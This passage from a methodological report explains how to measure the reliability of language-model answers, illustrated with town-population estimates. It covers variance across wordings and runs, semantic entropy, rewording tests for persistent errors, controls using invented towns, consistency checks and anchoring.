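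These variances are easier to interpret as standard deviations. A variance of 0.30 is a standard deviation of 0.55, so a typical town differs from the average by a factor of about 3.5. Wording and noise together typically shift a single answer by a factor of about 2.2, and averaging reduces this to about 1.2.

Now suppose that the variance between towns is only 0.02 and everything else stays the same.

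| Design | Calls per town | Ranking, variance 0.30 | Levels, variance 0.30 | Ranking, variance 0.02 | Levels, variance 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording × 1 run | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 1 wording × 50 runs | 50 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 10 wordings × 5 runs | 50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 50 wordings × 1 run | 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The model is no noisier than before, but the towns' average answers now typically differ from the overall average by only 38%, so the same noise hides most of the differences and a single answer is almost useless for ranking. Either the towns are close in size or the model doesn't distinguish between them. Fifty answers still rank them moderately well, but a reliability of 0.90 would take 32 wordings with five runs each. A reliability figure therefore applies only to the range of towns that produced it.

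Repeating one wording is a poor use of calls because fifty runs remove nearly all the chance variation but none of that wording's effect on each town's estimate. Fifty different wordings would work best if that many good ones could be written, but estimating the variances requires a pilot with some exact repeats.

Repeating one wording also makes answers look more reliable than they are. Someone who used only one wording would see a variance of 0.36 between towns, because the town × wording effect can't be separated from real differences between towns. They would calculate a reliability of 0.36/0.41, or 0.88, for a single answer, but its reliability across wordings is 0.73. Kishore's simulated ratings, which also vary the model, show a similar gap. Agreement between runs was about 0.93, but the reliability of one rating was 0.74 when other wordings and models counted as sources of error.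 Five runs of the same prompt raised it only to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances behind these numbers, so they illustrate the formulas but are not evidence of how real models behave.

When a study uses several models, how to treat their disagreement about particular towns depends on the claim being made. The disagreement is error if the aim is to know what any capable model would answer, but it is part of what is being measured if the aim is only to know what these three models answer on average. In Kishore's example, making the narrower claim raised the reliability from 0.93 to 0.98 with the same ratings.

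### Why more data can make an interval worse

Messing applies the same approach to AI evaluations under the name *total evaluation error*. In the safety experiment, four chatbots answered 36 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, leaving 141 responses after three refusals. Three language models then judged whether each response was safe, using five wordings of the judging instructions and eight repeats.

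The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated overall safety rate, and disagreement between judges about particular responses for another 16.7%. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but a further 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently. Chance had a large effect on single judgements but contributed less than 0.5% here, because the overall rate averages thousands of them.

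This decomposition shows where extra money would help. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error (the typical error of the average) by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only 5% more.

The usual 95% interval depends only on how much the items differ and shrinks as their number grows. Messing tested such intervals on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, but used language models as the judges. The target was the average result over three judges and five wordings. Intervals based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. Intervals that allowed for differences between judges and wordings contained it at least 95% of the time.

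The town example shows why. Someone estimates the average log population of the region's towns from *N* towns, with one wording and one run. The usual formula gives the average a variance of 0.41/*N*, but the wording's effect on all towns adds 0.01 however many towns there are. With 41 towns, the calculated standard error is 0.10 and the real one is 0.14, so a nominal 95% interval is right about 83% of the time. With 410 towns, it is right only about 45% of the time, because the interval narrows around the average for that one wording instead of the average across wordings.

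### Why studies disagree about wording

Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks by adding typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, personas and paraphrases, and recorded whether each answer was still right. For most of the open-weight models, about half of the variance in correctness came from differences between versions of the same question. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the share was more than a quarter. They ran each version only once, so these shares include some chance variation and are upper limits on the effect of the alterations.

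On MMLU, the share due to wording is 2.7% in Messing's analysis and over half in *Brittlebench*. Much of the difference arises because the two studies divide up different quantities. Messing splits the uncertainty in a model's average score over 200 questions, where changes in individual answers mostly cancel out. *Brittlebench* splits the variance of the individual answers, which includes all of those changes.

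With the invented town variances, wording accounts for 17% of the variance in a single answer (0.07 of 0.42). In an average over 100 towns, it accounts for 75% with one wording and one run, and 26% with ten wordings and five runs. All three percentages come from the same model and the same four variances, so a share of variance means little unless the study also gives the design and the quantity whose variance is being divided.

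The alterations also differed, since Messing compared four well-formed prompts and *Brittlebench* included deliberately damaged ones. Typos and other changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points, but paraphrases lowered it by no more than 0.4. Quotation marks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points, while paraphrases raised it slightly. GPT-5 was an exception and lost up to 5.7 points from paraphrasing. The share for true rewordings is therefore probably well below half for most of these models, though the average can stay steady while individual answers flip in both directions.

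Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models. They put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models, with 30 versions of the instructions and, separately, ten runs of one version. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across versions to the standard deviation across runs, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 valid pairs of model and question (42%). For those pairs, the noise was larger than the differences between models that researchers want to interpret as cultural.

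That figure would be lower under the stricter method of adding variances and taking the square root, instead of adding standard deviations. For example, standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.5 under the stricter method, but add up to 0.7. Twenty of the 30 versions were written in a friendly or combative tone, so the variation across versions includes the effect of tone as well as phrasing. And when models mostly agree on a question, the ratio is high even if each model is fairly steady, because the differences between models are small. Even so, a modest change of wording, from asking how important God is to asking about "the role of God", raised the median ratio from 0.95 to 1.45 and made that question look like the least reliable of the ten.

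How much of the spread comes from each source also depends on the task and on the feature that researchers measure. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4% of the variance in how many there were. Chance explained 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in number. Several prompts gave advice on how to be creative, so the 36% is not an effect of wording alone. However, the results for originality and number come from the same set of replies.

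Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, proposes that a model's answers change less with a prompt's wording when the model has the relevant knowledge. With 20 equivalent prompts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy at sorting questions by type ranged from 55% to 81%. When it rated how true political statements were, its average closeness to the fact-checkers' ratings stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 on a scale up to 1. The individual ratings varied much more than this average. Across both models that Liu tested, pairs of prompts gave identical ratings for only 46% to 71% of the statements. This doesn't support Liu's description of the result as "stubborn consistency", with the model wrong in the same way whatever the prompt.

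Different wordings of an opinion question may not share a single answer. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how far assertive phrasing shifts models' answers and found effects from 20 to 42.5 percentage points with three families of prompts. It treats wording as part of what such a test measures. A town's population, by contrast, has a true value that doesn't depend on how the question is worded. None of these studies measured numerical estimates of facts, so their percentages are a poor guide to the town question. A small pilot with the actual model and kind of quantity would be a better guide.

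### Stable mistakes count as reliable

The town effect *α* contains everything that stays the same when wording and run change, including mistakes. Write *s* for a town's own stable error, the part of its answers that is unrelated to the true values *x*. With the slope *b* from the earlier equation,

$$\sigma^2_\alpha = b^2\,\text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(s)$$

For the model that gives each person one fixed wrong birthday, all of *σ*²_α is Var(*s*), and the reliability would be close to 1 with any number of wordings or repeats. Adding models might not help, because models trained on the same text can share the same errors.

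Kishore built a bias of this kind into simulated data by having the language models give longer texts higher marks than human raters did. The bias increased the variance between texts, which raised reliability. The averaged ratings also passed every conventional test of agreement with the human raters, with a correlation of 0.88. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human marks with text length. A model that guessed a town's population from the length of its name could be just as consistent in its estimates.

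The equation allows one check that needs only the variance of the true populations. Since Var(*s*) can't be negative, *b*² can't exceed *σ*²_α/Var(*x*). If the true log populations have a variance of 0.30 and the answers only 0.02, the slope is at most 0.26, so the model understates the differences between towns by about three quarters or more. Low reliability also limits *validity*, which is how well the answers match the true values, but high reliability doesn't guarantee it. Even if the answers had the same variance as the true populations, 0.30, all of that variance could come from invented numbers.

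## Repeating and rewording the question

The grid of towns, wordings and repeats shows how a model behaves over many questions. Someone with only one question can still ask it again, in the same or different words, and see whether the answers agree. The best-known score for this is *semantic entropy*. Farquhar and colleagues published the current version in *Nature* in 2024, improving on an earlier one from the same group.

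### Computing semantic entropy

The first step is to sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1, though their blog post suggests about five are enough. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and used the entropy of the ten to predict whether that attempt was right.

The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. A second language model checks this by comparing each new answer with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group.

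Finally, if *p*_c is the share of the answers in group *c*, the entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

This is the "discrete" version, which needs only the answers. The full version weights each answer by its token probabilities, which many services don't reveal. The two versions perform about equally well.

If ten answers form groups of 6, 3 and 1, the terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy is 0 if all ten answers fall in one group, and rises to ln 10, or 2.30, if each forms its own group. Because 2.30 is the maximum for ten answers, a model choosing among a thousand equally likely values gets about the same entropy as one choosing among a million. The maximum for five answers is 1.61, so entropies from samples of different sizes aren't comparable.

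The method can wrongly separate answers or wrongly group them together. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a British digital television service as "1 October 1998" in some runs and "1998" in others, the method separated the two answers and flagged a confabulation. In another case, it grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although the question asked which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

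### Choosing a tolerance for numbers

Numerical answers have to be grouped by closeness rather than by identical meaning. The ten invented answers about the town's population were 4200, 3800, 4200, 4500, 4200, 5100, 3800, 42000, 4200 and 4600. An answer could join a group if it lies within a set percentage of the group's first member.

| Tolerance | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |
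| 5% | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.47 |
| 10% | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 9, 1 | 0.33 |

The same ten answers make the model look quite uncertain at the top of the table and nearly unanimous at the bottom. Anyone who picks the tolerance after seeing the answers can get almost any verdict, so it should be set beforehand, based on how large an error would matter in use. An estimate within 10% may be close enough for planning a school, but it isn't for checking a census return.

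Even with a fixed tolerance, the order of the answers can affect the result. At 10%, a group that starts with 4200 includes every answer from 3800 to 4600. If 3800 had come first, its group would have stopped at 4180, the group sizes would have been 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the entropy would have been 1.09. This happens because 3800 and 4600 are both within 10% of 4200 but not of each other. A simple remedy is to build the first group around the median answer, then repeat this with the remaining answers.

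Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. At a 10% tolerance, nine answers of 4200 and one of 5100 have an entropy of 0.33, and so do nine of 4200 and one of 42,000. For quantities, it therefore makes sense to report the standard deviation of the answers' logarithms as well.

### How well entropy predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six chat models from 2023, using 400 test questions from each of five sets that covered trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, web searches and school arithmetic. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, a right answer had a 0.790 probability of looking more certain than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The probability was 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wording, which counts every new phrasing as a new answer, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

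Later results are mostly worse. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from 0.52 to 0.68 for semantic entropy with GPT-3.5-Turbo on five sets of questions, although the paper promotes a rival method. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning can't fully explain the lower scores, because all six models that Farquhar and colleagues used were also instruction-tuned.

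The mixture of errors explains much of the difference. *Too Consistent to Detect* calls an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and the temperature-zero answer all have the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores follow from the definition, because a self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy. A right answer can at best tie with it, so the score can't rise much above 0.5.

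The overall score is an average over all the wrong answers, so it depends on how many of them are self-consistent. The averages in that experiment were about 0.88 for varying errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. With those figures, a score of 0.79 would mean that about one error in five was self-consistent, and 0.51 would mean almost nine in ten. These estimates are rough because the models and questions differed.

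Huang and colleagues found that models often repeated errors they had made with high probability. They put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an error as confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. The instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base versions. When they sampled these questions ten more times at temperature 0.7, the models gave the same false name again for 68.4% of the confident errors.

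However, such confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of the instruction-tuned models' wrong answers. That is too few to bring a score for all errors down to 0.51 unless the less confident errors also repeated, so the 0.51 probably applies only to the confident errors. Semantic entropy can still be useful on an ordinary mixture of questions, but how useful depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes.

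### Why rewording finds more than repeating

Repeating a question in the same words can't show how much the answer depends on the wording. *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* found that on some benchmarks, such as the medical test Med-HALT, more than half of the responses switched between right and wrong depending on the prompt.

Song and colleagues give a mathematical reason for rewording. Treat the question as a point *x* in a continuous space, the true answer as a function *f*\*(*x*), and the model's answer as another function, *f̂*(*x*). A rewording *x*′ is a small random step of size *σ* in a direction that leaves the true answer unchanged. They prove that, for small steps,

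$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\text{Var}\big[\hat f(x')\big] \approx \lVert \nabla \hat f(x)\rVert^2 \,\sin^2\theta$$

where *θ* is the angle between the direction in which the model's answer changes fastest and the direction in which the true answer does. Variation under rewording therefore shows that the model is responding to something that has no bearing on the truth.

The same formula shows why agreement proves much less. If every answer is 1,000 too high, both functions change in the same direction, so *θ* is zero and rewording produces no variation. The theorem also excludes any model whose answer doesn't depend on the question, such as one that always returns 17. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is too simple to describe a real language model, since text isn't a continuous space and the outputs aren't single numbers.

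### The rewording test

Kim and colleagues use rewording to sort errors into types. They take a question the model got wrong and ask it again in 30 paraphrases, each with three different instructions to answer briefly and five sampling settings, for a total of 450 combinations.

The paper calls an error a "semantic illusion", the term described earlier, if at least one combination corrects it, and a "confabulation" if the model stays wrong and confident throughout. *Recoverable error* and *persistent error* are clearer names, since this report has so far used confabulation more broadly. A third label, "expressed uncertainty", applies if no combination gives the right answer but the model expresses doubt or declines to answer at least once.

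Testing more rewordings can change an error's label from persistent to recoverable but never the reverse, so the share of persistent errors is an upper limit on the share of answers that the model can't produce. In practice the labels settle quickly. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed with those from all 30 at a kappa of 0.8 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Across sampling settings, Llama's responses matched word for word 34% of the time, while the labels matched 85% of the time.

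A paraphrase that gave away part of the answer would make an error look recoverable when it wasn't. To check for this, Kim and colleagues measured whether the paraphrases raised the model's probability for the right answer. On average, that probability barely changed for either type of error.

Allowing the model to express uncertainty greatly reduced persistent errors. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrong answers were persistent errors, 62% were recoverable and 2% came with expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues then added a fourth instruction that included "If uncertain, say: I don't know". The share of persistent errors fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while recoverable errors barely changed, at 64%.

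Most of the persistent errors that seemed confident thus came from prompts that left no room for doubt, much like DeepSeek's invented birthdays. But a single "I don't know" among hundreds of responses is enough to change the label, so the drop from 36% to 4% doesn't mean that the models would usually admit ignorance if allowed to.

The labels also predict which errors are easy to correct. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. Those that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. When "I don't know" was allowed, the rate for persistent errors was 2.2%. Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of persistent errors.

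This could look circular, since an error that survives rewording should be hard to fix by rewording. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question and that the gap also appears for methods that use no paraphrases. Uncertainty-based detection methods missed half of the persistent errors that remained once the model was allowed to answer "I don't know", although methods that use the model's internal activity did better on persistent errors.

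The main experiments tested only two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia-style questions with short answers. The percentages may be quite different for a leading model, but larger models' answers also change with wording. In one comparison in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), 23.3% of GPT-4o's wrong answers became right when the question was paraphrased, and 6.1% of its right answers became wrong.

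Finally, the test requires the right answer, so it can't be run on a town whose population nobody knows. It can be used on known cases to find out what kinds of errors a model makes when estimating similar quantities.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Kim and colleagues' rule can mistake luck for knowledge, as the earlier example of blind guessing among ten values showed. With quantities, the size of the problem depends on the tolerance. Suppose a model knows only that towns of this kind have a few thousand people, and that a guess on that basis has a 10% chance of landing within the tolerance. The chance of at least one hit in ten independent guesses is

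$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

With ten rewordings, the rule would then label about two thirds of pure guesses as recoverable.

The simplest correction is to require more hits than luck would usually produce. If a guess hits with probability *g*, the chance of *h* or more hits in *n* independent rewordings is

$$P(\ge h) = \sum_{k=h}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, g^k (1-g)^{n-k}$$

The table gives the number of hits needed to bring this chance below 5%.

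| Chance that a guess hits | At least one hit in 10 | Hits needed out of 10 | Hits needed out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 40% | 3 | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 4 | 7 |
| 25% | 94% | 6 | 13 |

The correction would matter at the hit rates that Kim and colleagues observed. For the median recoverable error, about five of the 30 paraphrases (17%) gave the right answer with Gemma and about four (13%) with Llama. A lucky guess is very unlikely when the answer is a name, so that many hits is convincing evidence that the model wasn't just guessing. But if the answer is a quantity and each guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that was only guessing would get four or more hits 35% of the time.

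The formula assumes that the guesses are independent, but a model often gives the same invented number in response to different wordings. If five of the ten rewordings return the same number, those five all hit or all miss. Five hits then happen by luck about 10% of the time, rather than the 0.2% given by the formula. A result for a single town can therefore be misleading even after the correction.

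With many towns, the effect of luck can be measured directly. Score each town's ten answers against the true population of another town of similar size, leaving out pairs where the original answer happens to match. Any hits are luck, and they include whatever dependence there is between the wordings. If *C* is the share of towns with at least one hit in this mismatched comparison and *R* is the share in the real one, then the share recovered beyond luck is

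$$K = \frac{R - C}{1 - C}$$

If the model recovers the right answer for a share *K* of the towns and gets a share *C* of the rest right by luck, then *R* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*C*. If *R* is 80% and *C* is 65%, *K* is 43%. If *R* were 62%, the share of recoverable errors that Kim and colleagues found for trivia, it would be below *C* and there would be no evidence of knowledge. The towns must be of similar size because otherwise a model that can only tell villages from cities would seem to know the individual places.

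### Errors that do not vary

In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) argue that hallucination appears as disagreement between answers to equivalent prompts. They ask a model ten paraphrases of a question at temperature zero, to remove sampling randomness, and record the share that gives the most common answer. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, averaged 23.8% originally and 55.9% after they removed about a third of its parameters.

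The paper's own example shows that a compressed model can become more consistent but less accurate. Asked for the largest planet, the original model gave a mixture of answers that included Jupiter, while the compressed model answered "the sun" six times out of ten. Flouro and Chadwick report this openly, and they avoid a contradiction by defining hallucination as instability, so a stable mistake counts as bias or missing knowledge instead. That definition makes the paper's title true whatever the evidence. Their company develops the compression method, and they tested it on one model.

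The evidence is against the claim that false answers can generally be detected by their variation. The self-consistent errors described earlier recur across samples of one wording. With Kim and colleagues' persistent errors, the model stays wrong when the question is reworded, although its wrong answer may change. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports confident errors that recur across prompts written by different people. Fifty-three people wrote their own prompts for overlapping sets of questions and drew 50 samples per question, for a total of 265,000. On 28% of questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who asked. This is weaker evidence than 53 independent replications, because an average of only 2.5 people tried each question with each model, and the participants were on the same course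 and may have shared code.

Some stable errors aren't confabulations, because the model has information that is wrong. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical rules and could classify 153 of the 571 wrong answers they gave without access to the rules. Of those 153, 66% gave an Australian rule that had since been replaced, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a value that appears in no rule. Invented values could be more common among the unclassified answers, because it is harder to show that no rule contains a value than to find one that does. In a small test with 15 items, the models' answers stayed the same 67% to 93% of the time when the questions were reworded.

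A model may also repeat an answer that is right for a different question. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked three models about passages that used familiar words in a special sense without defining them. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, and neither repetition nor stated confidence reliably showed that it was wrong. Similarly, if a planning report uses "population" to mean registered residents only, a model that saw the question about the town without the report could give the census figure every time.

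*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) treats persistent falsehoods and random inventions as different categories, and uses consistency across prompts to tell them apart. This sorts errors by behaviour but doesn't reveal their origin, because a model can repeat the same figure across prompts whether it is outdated or invented.

### What agreement and disagreement allow one to conclude

If the answers differ by more than the tolerance, no single run deserves much trust, but the most common answer may still be right. For GPT-4.1 on the science questions, Ding's figures imply that the most common answer was right about 35% of the time when fewer than 80% of the samples agreed, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

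Disagreement also depends on how hard the question is. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) changed mathematics problems in seven ways that kept their meaning and measured how often a model's answers disagreed. Other models failed more often on the problems with more disagreement, with rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.56 on two sets of problems. This held even among problems the first model had answered correctly.

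Qwen3-8B, for example, solved a hard problem about complex numbers in its original form. On seven altered versions, it chose the right option twice, chose the same wrong option three times, and gave no readable answer twice. On an easier problem, it got the original wrong but all seven altered versions right. Some alterations went beyond rewording, such as turning the problem into a dialogue or translating it into Chinese, so part of the disagreement may be due to trouble with the format.

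Agreement among samples can add very little information about whether an answer is right. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right for 48% of the science questions overall, and for 52% of those on which at least 80% of the samples agreed. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it wrote out its reasoning. Its majority answer was then right for 58% of the questions overall, and for 72% of those with at least 80% agreement.

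Agreement tracked accuracy more closely on a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Rank correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 across models and prompts, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 for the multiple-choice science questions. One likely reason is that samples often agree by chance on one of four options but rarely on one of a thousand numbers. Ding also shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. Both points suggest that agreement is more informative for open numerical questions, although a competition answer comes from calculation and a town's population mostly from memory.

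If nearly all the answers about the town fall within 10% of 4200 under several wordings, sampling noise and wording effects are small, and the model is very unlikely to be making up a new figure each time. The model may have learned the correct population or an outdated one, or it may be giving a typical value for a small town or repeating the same made-up figure. More repeats and rewordings can't separate these possibilities, because each can produce the same answers.

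## Testing estimates without knowing the right answer

One test is to repeat or reword a question, which leaves its correct answer unchanged. Other tests alter the question in a way that should change the answer by a predictable amount, or add something that shouldn't change it. None of these tests requires knowing the correct answer, so they work even for a town whose population nobody has counted.

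### Real, obscure and invented towns

A *control question* is one whose answer is known, unknowable or nonexistent, and people use it to see how the model behaves in that case. For population estimates, the most useful control question is about a town that doesn't exist.

Suppose a researcher asks a language model about three market towns in one region, wording the question ten ways for each town and running each wording five times. One town is well documented, one is real but obscure, and the researcher made up the third. The results in this example are hypothetical.

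| Town | Median answer | Standard deviation of answers (log10) |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 18,300 | 0.01 |
| Real but obscure | 4,200 | 0.14 |
| Made up | 4,100 | 0.15 |

The model's estimates for the obscure town have nearly the same centre and spread as its estimates for a place that doesn't exist, probably because it has information only about the reference class. Its estimate of 4,200 may still be close if the town is typical.

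One pair of towns can't settle the matter, because the obscure town might really have 4,200 people. With 30 obscure and 30 made-up towns, the researcher can compare how much the average answers differ from town to town. The variance between real towns, *σ*²_α, was the sum of a part that follows the true populations, *b*²Var(*x*), and a part that comes from stable errors, Var(*s*). A made-up town has no true population, so all the variance between made-up towns is stable invention. Subtracting it gives

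$$b^2\,\text{Var}(x) \approx \sigma^2_{\alpha,\text{real}} - \sigma^2_{\alpha,\text{made up}}$$

Suppose the variances are 0.020 for the obscure towns and 0.018 for the made-up ones, and official statistics show that the true log populations of such towns have a variance of 0.09. Then *b*² is about 0.02 and the slope *b* is about 0.15, compared with 1 for full knowledge. Even that small slope may be due to chance. With 30 towns of each kind, chance is an unlikely explanation only if one variance is nearly twice the other, and the test would detect a true slope of 0.4 only half the time.

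The subtraction assumes that the model fabricates as much for real names as for made-up ones. It also counts false information as knowledge. If the model has confused some obscure towns with larger namesakes, its answers for those towns will differ more than its answers for made-up ones, and the slope will look too high. The made-up names should resemble the real ones in length and style, since a model may guess a larger population for a town with "Great" in its name than for one with "Little". Checking the made-up names against a list of place names is also worthwhile, because plausible ones often turn out to be real.

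Two other controls guard against misreading the result. The first is a question with a famous answer, such as the population of a capital city. The model's answers should cluster tightly around the known figure. If they don't, the fault may lie in the prompt or in the program that reads the replies. The second is a question that no record could answer, such as how many people in the town ate toast on 3 March 1962. If those answers agree as closely as the answers about the town's population, then close agreement about the population is no evidence that the model has seen a census.

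Models differ greatly in how readily they invent answers to such questions, as the microbiology study with made-up species showed, and a newer model isn't necessarily better at declining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which presents the company's tests of the model, reports that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor but made slightly more false factual claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Control results therefore apply only to the model that produced them, and researchers have to collect them again after every update.

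If a model declines to estimate the population of made-up towns but answers for obscure real ones, it can at least tell the two apart, perhaps because familiar names produce different internal activity. Its estimates for the real towns may still be guesses.

### Do the numbers fit together?

Some relationships between quantities hold whatever the true values are. A distance in kilometres is 1.609 times the distance in miles. The share of residents under 18 and the share aged 18 or over add up to 100%. The populations of a town's districts add up to the town's population, and at least as many people live within 20 km of the market square as within 10 km. A researcher can ask for each quantity in a separate conversation, so that the model can't see its other answers, and check whether the estimates fit the relationship.

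The units test is good at catching a number that the model repeats regardless of the unit. A model that answers 42 when asked for a distance in miles, and 42 again when asked in kilometres, is not estimating the distance. But passing the test shows only that the two answers share a source. A model that invents 40 miles every time, and converts it to 64 km when asked, also passes.

Estimates can break a rule because of noise rather than real incoherence. Suppose the answers average 24% for under-18s and 71% for adults, each with a standard error of 2 points. They sum to 95%, and the standard error of the sum is 2.8 points, so the 5-point shortfall from 100% could easily be chance. Single answers are noisier than averages, so some will break the rules even if the averages obey them.

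A model's median estimates for the parts of a total often don't add up to its median for the whole, although means do. Suppose a model's estimate for each of a town's four districts has a median of 1,000 and a long tail of higher values (a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural-log scale). If the four errors are independent, the median for the whole town should be about 4,400, not 4,000. A researcher who insisted on 4,000 would wrongly mark the model as incoherent.

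Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran tests of this kind on language models that forecast events. The tests suit forecasting because no one knows the right answer until the event happens or fails to happen. They drew one set of questions from existing forecasting questions and another from news, then built groups of logically related questions from each. One of their measures of inconsistency was *arbitrage*, the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For example, if a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, a bettor can sell it a bet on each outcome for 60 cents, with each bet paying one dollar if it wins. Exactly one bet will win, so the bettor collects $1.20, pays out one dollar, and keeps 20 cents.

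Coherence did predict accuracy. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Across forecasters, it correlated strongly with two checks on conditional probability. The simpler one tests the rule

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$$

and the other extends it to three events. A model that gives *A* a 60% chance, and *B* a 50% chance if *A* happens, should give both together 30%.

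One possible reason these checks are informative is that a model can't pass them all by giving every question the same answer. A model that always answers 50% passes the check on opposites, since 50% and 50% add up to 100%. But it fails the conditional rule, because 50% of 50% is 25%, and it answers 50% there too.

The correlation compares whole forecasters, so it is much less useful for judging a single forecast. Stronger models may be better at both logic and prediction, in which case coherence would indicate general ability without guaranteeing that any one answer is accurate. However, Paleka and colleagues point out that a stronger model can have a worse Brier score if its training data end earlier, because it knows less about recent events.

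Estimates of quantities can be consistent with each other and still be far off. If a model doubles every population, its figures for the districts still add up to its figure for the town, and its figure for the region is still larger than the town's. Inconsistent estimates are strong evidence that at least one is wrong. Passing a consistency check rules out careless invention, but the check can't detect an error that affects every estimate in the same way.

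### Adding a number that has no bearing on the answer

Psychologists call it *anchoring* when an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. To test a model for it, a researcher adds a number with no connection to the town, such as a reference code for the request, and compares the answers when the code is low and when it is high. On a logarithmic scale, the pull is

$$\text{pull} = \frac{\log(m_{\text{high}}/m_{\text{low}})}{\log(a_{\text{high}}/a_{\text{low}})}$$

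where *a* is the inserted number and *m* is the median answer that follows it. A pull of 0 means that the code had no effect, and a pull of 1 means that the answers moved fully in step with it.

In an invented example, the median answer for the obscure town is 3,600 with the code 800 and 5,400 with the code 80,000. The answers differ by a factor of 1.5 and the codes by a factor of 100, so the pull is 0.09. Even a pull this small means that changing the code raises the population estimate by 50%. With only ten answers for each code and the spread from the table above, a shift of this size would be about twice its standard error, so a serious test needs more answers.

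Ignorance should make the pull stronger. Suppose the model treats the code as a very poor measurement of the population. A sensible way to combine it with existing knowledge is to weight it by

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{hint}}}$$

where the two variances describe how uncertain the model is and how unreliable it takes the hint to be. If the hint has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 units, the weight is about 0.08 for the obscure town, with its standard deviation of 0.15 or so, and 0.0004 for the well-documented one. So the useful comparison is between towns. If the code moves the answers for obscure towns and leaves those for well-documented towns alone, the model probably has firmer knowledge of the second group.

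The inserted number has to be irrelevant. "Is the population more or less than 80,000?" is a bad anchor because people don't usually ask that about a village, so a model that raises its estimate in response is making a reasonable inference. An estimate that doesn't move toward the anchor doesn't prove that the model knows the answer, because Gemma's 17 and other fixed inventions could also stay the same whatever number is inserted.

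### Putting an earlier answer back into the prompt

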